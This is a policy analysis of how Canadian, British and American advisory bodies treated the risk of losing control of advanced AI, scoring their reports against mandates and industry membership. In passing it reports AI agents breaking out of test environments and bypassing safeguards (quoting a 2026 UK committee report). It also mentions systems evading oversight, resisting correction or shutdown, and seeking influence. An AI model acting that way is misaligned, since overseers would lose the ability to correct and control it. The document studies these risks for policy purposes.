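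By September 2025 the council had two new co-chairs, Diane Gutiw of the consultancy CGI and Olivier Blais of Moov AI, and both joined the task force. Earlier that year the government had asked Bengio to chair a separate advisory group on safe and secure AI. The gap in the task force's reports may therefore have an innocent explanation. Members may have assumed that the other group would cover loss of control, and officials may have assumed the same when they wrote the questions. Dividing the work this way is reasonable as long as somebody brings the two sets of advice together before the government writes its strategy.

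Members of Parliament heard about superintelligence more directly. In 2023 and 2024 the House of Commons industry committee studied a bill containing Canada's first proposed AI law. Bengio told the committee in February 2024 that AI with superhuman abilities could arrive within two decades, or even within a few years, and that society was not ready. He urged members to pass the law quickly even if it was imperfect. Jérémie Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, wanted the law to bar companies from training models with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they could show the models lacked dangerous abilities.

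That proposal would have scored 3 in a commission's report, but it was only one witness's opinion at a committee hearing. The committee was still working through the bill when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025. The suspension killed the bill, so the members never reported on what they had heard.

The hearings differed from the task force in two ways, so it is hard to say why the subject came up in the hearings but apparently not in the task force. The committee had invited people who work on extreme risks. It was also examining a law meant to limit harm, whereas Solomon had asked mostly how to build an industry. Ramadori's report is slight evidence that the second difference mattered more, since he also knew the subject but, as far as the press accounts show, answered the questions he had been given.

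By the time of the sprint, the AI law had little support in government. Solomon had already suggested that he would not revive it as a whole, and Debow advised him not to bring it back. Bengio has since joined the new National Council on AI, whose written mandate includes safer AI. The council's first report will show what Canadian advisers write when the specialist is a member and the mandate mentions safety.

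## United Kingdom: the same adviser under two different mandates

Sam Ramadori's advice to Canada's government may have reflected the questions ministers asked him more than what he knew. The effect of such questions is easier to judge in Britain, where two governments gave the same adviser, the technology investor Matt Clifford, very different tasks. Clifford helped Rishi Sunak's Conservative government prepare the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Less than nine months later, Keir Starmer's new Labour government asked him how Britain could profit from AI.

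Clifford's outside interests were much the same in both jobs. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start technology businesses and takes shares in them. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. In June 2023 he told TalkTV that within two years AI models could be dangerous enough to kill many people, and he described the longer-term fear that machines would become more intelligent than humans.

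### Two tasks and two texts

The government's papers for Bletchley limited the agenda to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and to two kinds of danger, misuse and loss of control. One discussion on the first day was solely about loss of control. Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former senior official, represented the prime minister in the preparations. Much of their work was persuading other governments and companies to attend and reach some agreement.

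In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU agreed that substantial risks might come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", partly because nobody fully understands what AI models can do. They thought the harm could be catastrophic, and they encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and reduce it.

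The declaration scores 2 on the treatment scale. The signatories treated loss of control as real and gave a reason, though only in a few sentences. Their call for "context-appropriate transparency" is too vague for a 3 because each company can decide what the phrase means.

In the terms of reference for Clifford's second mandate, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), the UK government asked him how Britain could build a globally competitive AI sector, use AI to raise productivity and improve public services, and strengthen "enablers" such as data and infrastructure. None of the questions was about harm. With support from civil servants, he wrote the resulting plan, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), in the first person. It scores 0 because he discusses neither loss of control nor misalignment.

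| | Bletchley summit | AI Opportunities Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Conservative | Labour |
| Task | International agreement on the risks of frontier AI | Growth and adoption |
| Clifford's role | One of two representatives of the prime minister | Sole named author |
| Text | Declaration negotiated by governments | 50 recommendations |
| Treatment score | 2 | 0 |
| Competitiveness share | Not applicable | 70%, or 98% with borderline cases |

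Of the 50 recommendations, 35 clearly concern competitiveness. Nineteen of those are about getting government and business to use AI. The rest cover computing power, talent, regulators' duty to promote growth, and a new unit to create national champions. Another 14 are borderline, half of them about access to data. Only one is clearly outside the category, and it concerns the AI Safety Institute, the government laboratory that Sunak had launched at Bletchley to test advanced models.

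The text thus changed greatly when Clifford's task changed, although he was the same man with the same interests. This is better evidence that the mandate matters than anything in France or Canada. The mandate wasn't the only difference between the two texts, however. Clifford helped bring about the declaration, but diplomats from many countries negotiated it, so it doesn't show what he would have written alone. The governing party had also changed.

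Clifford also had an official reason to leave loss of control out of the Plan. In the statement appointing him, reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a separate law that would cover the few companies developing the most powerful models and give the institute a permanent legal basis. Clifford could reasonably have assumed that somebody else was dealing with the danger.

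### What Clifford wrote about safety

Clifford asked the government to "continue to support and grow" the institute and to expand its research on model testing, the basic science of safety and society's resilience. He praised it as the first such body to test frontier models before their release. He also urged ministers to explain quickly how they would regulate those models, and to protect the trust the institute had built.

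This is firmer support for a safety body than France's commission gave. But Clifford's stated reasons are that the institute brings Britain international influence and attracts good researchers. He does not mention what it might find. A separate recommendation to fund new testing tools is meant to "increase trust and adoption". Neither recommendation mentions that some researchers expect advanced models to resist correction.

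The omission is odder because Clifford expected AI to advance fast. He wrote that developers used 10,000 times as much computing power to train their leading models in 2024 as in 2019, and that a similar increase was likely by 2029. He also expected "very soon" to see systems that could take an objective, make a plan and act on it. He argued that the countries that build such systems will decide what values they reflect, "including their approach to safety". He concluded that Britain therefore needs its own companies at the frontier.

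The argument is respectable and close to the safety case for Ramadori's alliance of middle powers, but Clifford assumes that whoever owns a system can direct it. He also judged the dangers of investing too little to be much greater than those of investing too much, without counting the dangers of what the systems themselves might do.

### Where the government's concern came from

If the mandate has this much influence, the government's view matters more than its adviser's. For several years the government focused almost entirely on growth. In 2017 ministers asked Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, an executive at the drug-discovery company BenevolentAI, how to expand the AI industry. They made 18 recommendations on data, skills, research and adoption. Their review would score at most 1, and the even split between one professor and one executive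 made no visible difference.

Hall and Pesenti also proposed an AI Council, which brought together people from business, universities and the public sector. In January 2021 it published a Roadmap with 16 recommendations on research, skills, data, public trust and adoption, but it did not recommend a policy on machines that might escape control. At least one member, Marc Warner, came to worry about such machines. Warner, who ran the AI company Faculty, told the BBC in 2023 that governments might eventually have to ban the most powerful systems.

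The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, was the first official text to take the subject seriously. Under the heading "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", ministers said they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and "non-aligned" means misaligned. The passage is short, but in it the government promised to assess long-term safety across departments and to monitor AI progress more precisely. That merits a 2. The strategy came more than two years before the Bletchley summit, when most governments ignored the question.

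It is not clear who put the sentence there. The AI Council had the best formal claim to influence. In the UK government's *New strategy to unleash the transformational power of Artificial Intelligence*, the council's chair, Tabitha Goldstaub, welcomed ministers' acceptance of the Roadmap's "key recommendation", but this was only to have a national strategy. The University of Birmingham (2021) called the strategy "reassuringly familiar" to anyone who knew the 2017 review and the Roadmap, and listed skills, adoption and innovation among the inherited themes, but not general AI.

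The Office for AI, a small civil-service unit, drafted the strategy, and researchers outside government may have helped. In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that studies extreme risks, had published *Future Proof*, which urged ministers to track progress in AI and bring more technical experts into government. The strategy's action points closely resemble these recommendations. Officials could have had the same ideas without reading it, since Oxford and Cambridge both had institutes working on these questions. Either way, the sentence probably came from people who were on no commission, and no one could have predicted it from the AI Council's membership.

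### The Taskforce and its advisory board

Sunak announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million, according to UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023). Safety was only part of its job, which BusinessCloud says also included finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own capabilities. In September its leaders renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and announced an advisory board. They wanted a neutral body to test models so that companies would not be "marking their own homework", in the taskforce's words.

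techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a notice from an industry association, lists seven members of the board:

| Member | Post | Main count |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford, vice-chair | Prime minister's representative for the summit, co-founder of Entrepreneur First | Other business |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, head of the Mila research institute in Montreal | Academia |
| Head of the Alignment Research Center | Runs a non-profit that studies misalignment | Civil society |
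| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Government |
| Matt Collins | Deputy national security adviser | Government |
| Alex van Someren | Chief scientific adviser for national security | Government |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Doctor and professor of general practice | Academia |

No member worked for an AI developer, though the wide count might include one, the head of the Alignment Research Center, who had earlier led a team at OpenAI. Two of the seven members knew the research on loss of control in depth and three dealt with national security, a very different mix from that of France's commission.

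The government became concerned about AI before it appointed the advisory board, and it chose members who shared that concern. On 24 May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". He announced the summit in early June and made Ian Hogarth chair of the Taskforce later that month. Hogarth, a technology investor, had written in the *Financial Times* in April that companies should slow down the race to build "God-like AI". Ministers did not name the advisory board until September.

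The board's members may still have strengthened the government's resolve, and they gave the Taskforce credibility with researchers it wanted to hire. But if outsiders changed Sunak's mind in the spring, company executives were among the most likely to have done so, which is the opposite of what critics of France's commission would expect.

The Taskforce mainly built an organisation rather than producing a report. Hogarth wrote in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that by late October 2023 it had tripled its research team and signed up 11 partner organisations, some of them to work on deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced recruits including Jade Leung, a specialist in the governance of frontier models, and Rumman Chowdhury, who evaluated social harms. The government also published a discussion paper for the summit, with a section on loss of control that described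 both people handing over decisions and systems seeking influence for themselves.

In November the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes it as the first state-backed body focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest. AISI would test for loss of control, among other things. A year into the work, it had more than 30 technical researchers and had kept Bengio and the security officials as advisers.

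### Two inquiries by the House of Lords

Legislators are a useful comparison because ministers do not choose them for a particular answer and they have to hear evidence from several sides. In 2018 a Lords committee chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, after receiving more than 200 written submissions. The peers knew about the fear of superintelligent machines but chose to concentrate on nearer-term problems such as bias, data monopolies and jobs. One of their five proposed principles was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. The report scores 1. In 2020 a follow-up report by the Lords Liaison Committee warned the government against complacency. CMS's *National AI Strategy* counts that follow-up among the papers leading to the 2021 strategy.

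Another Lords committee, the Communications and Digital Committee, returned to the subject in *Large language models and generative AI*, published in February 2024. It distinguished catastrophic risk, for example thousands of deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage, from risks to human existence. The committee thought a catastrophe was unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out, because the abilities of new models were getting harder to predict and control. It considered an existential disaster almost certain not to happen within three years and highly unlikely within ten.

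They also asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of the technical routes to catastrophe and the warning signs of each. That recommendation is specific enough that it could support a 3, but a 2 seems fairer because they mostly discussed biological weapons, cyberattacks and infrastructure failures, and gave much less space to systems that escape control.

The peers also worried about capture, warning that officials without enough technical knowledge might come to depend on a small group of industry experts. They recommended outside criticism of policy and better training for civil servants. But they also thought the government had become too focused on extreme risks and was neglecting the opportunities. They were more sceptical of existential risk than the prime minister, who had just spent a day discussing it with AI executives. They had no mandate to promote the industry,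 although peers can have business interests of their own.

Critics who are suspicious of the companies can read this as support for their view, since talk of distant danger might distract ministers from competition law or copyright, an argument the peers had heard from witnesses. But a government could then be called "captured by industry" whether it talks about loss of control or ignores it, which makes the accusation hard to test by reading what a government publishes.

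### Clifford's investments

Starmer endorsed the Plan on the day of publication and named Clifford his unpaid AI adviser. In the UK government's formal response, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer boasted of commissioning the work "within days" of the election. Some people in the industry were uneasy that one investor had written the policy. *Revealed*, an investigation by Democracy for Sale, a news site that covers money in politics, reported that Clifford had financial interests in almost 500 technology companies. One of its sources objected to giving the job to a man who "runs the firm with the most AI investments in Europe".

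The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published its list of Clifford's interests, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, on 10 October 2024, after the September deadline for his advice. An update in February 2025 recorded that he had sold his shares in Faculty, Warner's company. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that the list omitted a role at an investment fund, although the site understood that Clifford had told the department about it. Clifford said he believed the department's safeguards had dealt with any conflict.

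According to a register entry from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a member of Clifford's family was a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI and had spent time on loan to the department. The centre is a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced systems, so if personal ties shaped his views, they did not all favour the industry.

Several of the Plan's recommendations would help the companies Entrepreneur First invests in. Clifford wanted the government to buy from start-ups more quickly, invest in them directly, and set copyright rules on AI training at least as favourable as the EU's. The copyright proposal angered artists. In *Who is Matt Clifford?*, Kobie quotes the film director Beeban Kidron, who said that if you listen only to those who stand to benefit from a policy, "you will hear that it is a great idea".

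Clifford's investments explain his proposals to support start-ups better than they explain the score of 0, because they gave him hardly any reason to avoid the subject of systems that people cannot stop. Most start-ups buy access to large models instead of training them, and Kyle's promised law would have applied only to the few developers of the most powerful systems, with no new rules for their customers. Strict tests for loss of control would therefore have cost most of Clifford's companies little.

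Businesses also influenced the Plan through the evidence it cites. One of its best-known figures, Clifford's estimate that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, comes from a report called *Google's Impact in the UK*, although Google had no seat on his one-man commission. His footnotes also cite interviews with business leaders.

Clifford left the adviser's job in June 2025 for personal reasons (Nugent, 2025, *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister’s advisor on AI*) but stayed on as chair of ARIA. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America, and planned to keep the ARIA post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter published by the House of Commons.

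A letter from the science minister, McDonald (2026), gives this timeline. Officials learned of Clifford's job at Anthropic on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, including that he would take no part in decisions that might benefit the company. Anthropic announced his appointment on 2 September, and four days later he decided to give up the ARIA chair. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) notes that Clifford presented this as his own choice, while *The Guardian* reported that MPs had forced him out. He remained chair until 6 November, and ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic in the meantime.

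The job came 20 months after the Plan, so it is weak evidence of his motives when he wrote it. Even the wide count would miss it, because that count excludes later jobs. An adviser who hopes to work for a developer one day has an interest that no register records. If he had hoped to work for Anthropic, that interest would, unexpectedly, have favoured more attention to the dangers, since the company's chief executive had complained that governments were paying them too little.

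### The renamed institute and the missing law

In February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told the Commons that the new name better reflected what the team had always done, and that its work did not centre on free speech or bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Others suspected the change was a gesture to the Trump administration. It mattered less for loss of control than for social harms, because the institute kept testing whether people could control advanced models.

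Access to those models remained voluntary. In 2023 Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the Taskforce's researchers deep access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September 2026. This was within days of Clifford's appointment, though nothing suggests a connection. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as on a "delicate path", useful to Britain because it keeps in touch with the leading developers just as demands to regulate them grow. Clifford had wanted any new law to preserve that collaboration, but Anthropic's refusal showed that the institute could do little when a company withdrew its cooperation.

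In July 2024 Kyle promised to consult "shortly" on his law, but more than two years later the institute still had no legal power to demand a model. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that in October 2026 the government could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should cover. Four days later it announced a package of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). According to Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the package included changes to existing laws and a new system for responding to incidents. Ministers had accepted all 50 of Clifford's recommendations, but the law meant to deal with loss of control never reached Parliament. The Plan left out loss of control, and the excuse that a separate law would cover it looks much weaker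 now than it did in 2024.

The people who advised ministers after Clifford had ties to both sides of that policy. Leung, by then the institute's chief technology officer, succeeded him as the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025. She had worked on governance at OpenAI before joining the Taskforce, so the wide count, read generously, would list her under AI developer even though she was a safety official. James Wise became chair of the Sovereign AI unit, which Clifford had proposed as a way to build up national champions. Wise is a partner at the investment firm Balderton Capital and, like Clifford, invests in the kind of company the unit is meant to help.

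MPs were less patient than ministers. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of 11 backbenchers from three parties, published *Guardrails for growth*. The MPs wrote that AI agents had "broken out of test environments", entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. They listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to examine models, enforceable containment or a "power to stop". The report scores 3, the highest of any British text here, even though the committee's remit is business and trade. The date may explain the score as well as the MPs' independence does, because they had seen far more evidence than the peers of 2018 or 2024.

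Twelve days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wanted the G20 countries to reach an agreement in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reported a warning from the institute, which said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. Clifford's plan had asked the government to expand the institute but had not mentioned the risk of losing control of AI.

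## United States: bodies with different rosters in one country

Clifford's two jobs show how much an adviser's text can change with the task. The United States makes it easier to compare different groups of advisers, because federal officials, technology executives, a mixed committee and members of Congress have all written about advanced AI for the same government since 2016. Their tasks and dates also differed, so the comparison cannot completely isolate the effect of membership. But if AI developers' share of the seats strongly shaped these texts, some pattern should be visible.

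### The officials' report of 2016

The subcommittee that produced the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) included officials from 20 departments and agencies but no company executives. The White House published the report in the last months of Barack Obama's presidency.

The officials fairly described the fear of losing control, in which an AI able to design better AIs might set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave people with no say over their future, or extinct. They then concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

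They thought machines were very unlikely to match human general intelligence within 20 years. They also argued that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified: address security, privacy and safety problems in existing systems, and fund research into more capable ones.

The argument about policy is better than the forecast, which has ten years left to run and already looks much less reliable. Engineers who learn to keep a self-driving car safe on an unfamiliar road may learn something that helps with smarter machines. But some measures are useful only against loss of control. Testing whether a model would resist shutdown does little to protect privacy, for example, and a government that waits for everyday problems to justify such tests will start late. In 2016, though, nobody had a model worth testing in that way.

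The passage scores 1 on the treatment scale, though the officials, unlike France's commission, explained how people might lose control. They had asked for outside views through five public workshops and a request that drew 161 responses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on keeping very capable AI safe, sent in comments, and its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes the officials' conclusion. So the officials had heard the warning and set it aside before Congress gave any executive a seat on an AI commission.

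### Schmidt's commission on national security

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018 to advise on developing AI for security and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. Other members included Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business; Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore of Google.

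Three of the 15 members (20%) worked for AI developers. The wide count also includes Schmidt, who was still advising Google's parent company when the work began, which raises the share to 27%. France's commission also had 15 seats and the same two percentages. If those percentages determined what a commission writes, the two reports should treat loss of control alike.

The American report, published in March 2021, is mostly a plan for staying ahead of China, which the commissioners thought could become the leading AI power within a decade. They wanted yearly spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion by 2026, and American chips to stay two generations ahead of Chinese ones. A chapter on autonomous weapons also considers how people might lose control of a conflict. Opposing systems could react to each other at machine speed, in ways nobody had tested, and escalate the fighting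 before a commander could intervene.

To reduce that danger, the commissioners asked the United States to affirm that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. They also suggested talking to both countries about "tripwires", limits built into military systems to prevent automatic escalation. In another chapter, they called for more testing of military AI and more research on making it reliable.

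The report scores 3 for military systems because weapons that escalate faster than anyone can stop them fit the definition of loss of control. It scores at most 1 for general AI because the commissioners planned around the narrower systems of their day. They described the danger of autonomous weapons well, but rivalry with China led them to accept it. They opposed a treaty banning these weapons, partly because they expected Russia and China to ignore it.

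The mandate probably explains much of the difference from France, since a commission on defence can hardly avoid asking what happens when a weapon malfunctions. The drafters may matter too, because the executives may have done little more than approve the passages that earn the 3. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* lists 29 staff under research and analysis, three with military ranks. The outside contributors include Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, both known for their work on autonomous weapons.

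Financial interest is easier to see in what the commission wanted the government to buy. More federal spending on computing would help the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which all had someone on the commission. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while chairing it.

The public saw little of the commission's early work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued in 2019 to get the commission's records and open its meetings. The suit relied partly on the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires most outside bodies that advise the president or a federal agency to announce their meetings, let the public attend and release their papers. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in December 2019 that the commission was a government agency and had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Government lawyers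 then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, but McFadden ruled in June 2020 that the commission was both.

The commission held its later full meetings in public, but the 1972 act generally lets subgroups meet in private if they report to the full committee. Outsiders could therefore hear commissioners approve a chapter without learning who had written it or what earlier drafts contained.

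### Two texts from one committee in one month

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress provided for in a 2020 law, had a more varied roster. *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*, a notice from NIST, the government's standards agency, lists the first members, appointed in April 2022. Six of the 27 (22%) worked for companies that count as AI developers: Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Nvidia. Seven came from other businesses, seven from academia and seven from civil society.

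At least one of the civil society members in that even split had ties to Schmidt. Yll Bajraktari, the former executive director of Schmidt's commission, counts as civil society because he ran the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work.

The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stronger safety rules, points out in its *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023) that the law lists "progress toward artificial general intelligence" among the committee's topics.

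In October 2023 the committee published two short texts on the subject. One of them, NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), is two sentences long. In it the committee writes that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks" and should not crowd out AI's opportunities either. Both sentences are about how much attention the risk deserves and neither denies it, so a member who thought extinction quite likely could have agreed to them. The committee gave no reasons, named no author and recorded no vote or dissent. The statement scores 1, which is generous because it does not mention loss of control by name.

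NAIAC's members sound more worried in the seven-page *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023). They warn of a growing risk that AI systems will find ways around the measures people use to oversee or limit them, and they list misaligned superintelligent AI among the possible long-term dangers. They also pass on experts' advice to require "kill switches" for rogue systems and to fund classified research on accidental loss of control. They add that experts disagree about how likely such risks are and whether any threatens human existence.

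This text scores 2. The analysis is only a few sentences long, but the members treat the danger as real and describe how it might arise. It falls short of a 3 because they attribute the remedies to "experts" and recommend none themselves. The government also lists it among NAIAC's non-decisional documents.

Some of the evidence is poor. The members cite a newspaper article for the claim that AI systems might bypass their safeguards, but the article is about researchers who broke chatbots' safety controls. They cite a *Forbes Advisor* page of AI statistics for the claim that AI might act unpredictably. Their better sources are the statements Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell prepared for the US Senate that summer.

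The committee thus produced a 1 and a 2 in the same month with the same roster, so its membership cannot explain the difference, though the way it divided the work might. Its AI Futures working group prepared the findings after a public hearing on 3 August 2023, at which Bengio, Russell and Francesca Rossi of IBM spoke. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists the group's members as of April 2024. Three of the six came from AI developers: Jack Clark of Anthropic, Ashley Llorens of Microsoft and Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon. If the group was much the same the previous autumn, half of the people who prepared the text that expressed more alarm worked for companies that build AI.

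A different working group wrote NAIAC's *AI Safety* (May 2024), which is more sceptical. Its six contributors came from Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce, a small AI company, Stanford and Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects. *AI Safety* calls the evidence for catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative" and credits that judgement to two professors, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown. Both had spoken at the committee's safety hearings in March 2024, as had staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

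The contributors mainly recommended that the new US AI Safety Institute treat safety as a broad field, covering biased software as well as advanced models. They made a reasonable case, citing a survey in which 86% of generative AI evaluations tested what a system could do and the rest tested its effects on people or society. They mention alignment research only to say that it has proved hard to measure. The text scores 1 because it never discusses how people might lose control of AI.

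The committee drew its doubts about catastrophe from academics and its clearest warning from a group in which developers were well represented. One would expect the opposite if speakers simply followed their financial interests. Talk of distant dangers may also suit the industry, as some critics argued in Britain, but two groups of six people are too few to settle the question. The choice of witnesses seems to have influenced the texts more directly, since each closely follows what its speakers had said.

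Witnesses before the full committee mostly raised other concerns. In June 2023 alone, it heard 27 speakers from civil-rights groups, unions and similar organisations. Few people wrote in about advanced AI. NIST's *NAIAC Public Comments* lists a single comment for the October 2023 meeting, from Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy.

Members could disagree publicly. Four of them had added a separate section to the committee's first annual report, arguing that AI policy should start from people's rights, including workers' rights. Nobody added a section objecting to the statement on existential risk. Clark, whose company often warned about such dangers, may have agreed with the wording, or may have thought two sentences weren't worth disputing.

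The committee's influence is hard to judge. Its members noted with satisfaction that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 matched many of their recommendations, such as a chief AI officer in each agency. They also listed their December 2023 proposal for an AI Safety Institute as one the White House had carried out, although the government had already launched the institute in November.

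### The committee since January 2025

Eight days after Donald Trump returned to office, the committee voted for ten priorities for his administration. *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, puts competitiveness and innovation first among their common themes. The priorities cover subjects such as health, education, small business and law enforcement, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump*. One proposal was to give the AI Safety Institute a legal basis and more money. Another was a national campaign to teach people about AI, which the member responsible for it hoped would "lower fear".

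The committee has done little in public since then. The government later renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce appoints NAIAC's members for three years, so the terms of the first 27 would have run out in spring 2025 unless the commerce secretary renewed them. In July 2026 the committee's official page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, listed no upcoming meetings, and people had to send an email to find out who the members were.

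The agency still invites nominations and has told candidates that they may have to advise on the administration's AI Action Plan, including innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. Its April 2025 Federal Register notice bars registered lobbyists but not executives of the companies that employ them.

### Four texts from 2024

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security named 22 members to its AI Safety and Security Board. Seven of them (32%) ran companies that develop AI: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and the heads of Amazon's cloud business, IBM and Nvidia. The board also included civil-rights leaders, among them Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

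The department developed a voluntary framework with the board and published it in November 2024. It covers the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and telephone networks, and divides responsibility among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. It recommends that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, align them with human values and support independent assessment of the riskiest models.

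Those steps would help against loss of control, but the framework does not really explain how people might lose it. The treatment scale has no good place for a document that proposes safeguards without describing the risk, and a 1 is the nearest fit. Altman and Amodei had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so at least two board members knew the argument. The board's task was to protect infrastructure, and the framework covers that. The department ended the membership of all its advisory committees in January 2025, two months after the framework appeared.

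The bluntest warning came from Gladstone AI, a consultancy with four employees that the State Department hired in November 2022 to study the security risks of weaponised and misaligned AI. In its survey of the field, the firm judged that within four years AI would "plausibly introduce WMD-level risks", meaning harm on the scale of weapons of mass destruction, through weaponisation, accidents or loss of control. Its action plan, published in March 2024, proposed a new federal agency and a legal limit on the computing power companies could use to train a model without permission.

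The plan would score 3, but Gladstone was a contractor with no roster to count, and the State Department said the findings did not represent the government's views. The contract covered misaligned AI from the start, so the text again matches the mandate. NAIAC's paper on safety cites a *TIME* article about the work, so its contributors knew of it.

Congressional leaders appoint the 12 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission to examine the risks of economic ties with China. In November 2024, the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence, and made this the first recommendation in its annual report. The commission scores 0 because it did not address whether anyone could control the resulting system.

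No executive of an AI developer sat on that commission. Most members were former officials, congressional staff or specialists on China and trade. Jacob Helberg had the closest tie, as an adviser to the head of the data-analysis company Palantir who had earlier worked on policy at Google. The wide count might classify him as an AI developer, which would give developers one of the 12 seats. He publicly defended the idea of a race, but the other 11 members also had a say. Members who spend their careers on competition with China are likely to see a new technology as part of that competition, whoever employs them.

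The House of Representatives set up a task force in February 2024, with 12 members from each party. Its leaders were Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has a master's degree in AI and a video-game company, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the statement on extinction risk. The task force's report of December 2024 has 89 recommendations and chapters on subjects from privacy and copyright to farming, but none on loss of control. It scores at most 1. Lieu's presence did not bring the subject in, just as Altman's and Amodei's had not on the Homeland Security board, which counts against the idea that one informed member is enough.

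| Text | Seats held by AI developers, main count | Task | Treatment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' report, 2016 | None | Survey of AI policy | 1 |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | 3 of 15 (20%) | Defence and security | 3 for weapons, at most 1 for general AI |
| NAIAC statement, October 2023 | 6 of 27 (22%) when appointed | General advice | 1 |
| NAIAC findings, October 2023 | 6 of 27 (22%) when appointed | General advice | 2 |
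| NAIAC paper on safety, May 2024 | 6 of 23 (26%) | General advice | 1 |
| Homeland Security framework, 2024 | 7 of 22 (32%) | Critical infrastructure | 1 |
| US-China commission's proposal, 2024 | None of 12 | Competition with China | 0 |
| House task force, 2024 | None of 24 | Future legislation | At most 1 |

No text from the three bodies without developers scored above 1. The two highest scores came from bodies where developers held about a fifth of the seats. This doesn't show that executives make reports more cautious, since there are only eight texts and several scores could move by a point. But the table also doesn't support the claim that more developers mean less attention to the risk. The bodies' tasks fit the scores somewhat better than their shares of developers do, with the NAIAC statement and findings as the clear exception.

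Publication dates explain less of the difference in scores than one might expect. The text that scored 3 came out in 2021, before ChatGPT, while all four 2024 texts in the table score 1 or less. By 2024 far more evidence was available, and several members of these bodies had helped produce it or had spoken about it publicly.

### What "fairly balanced" means in law

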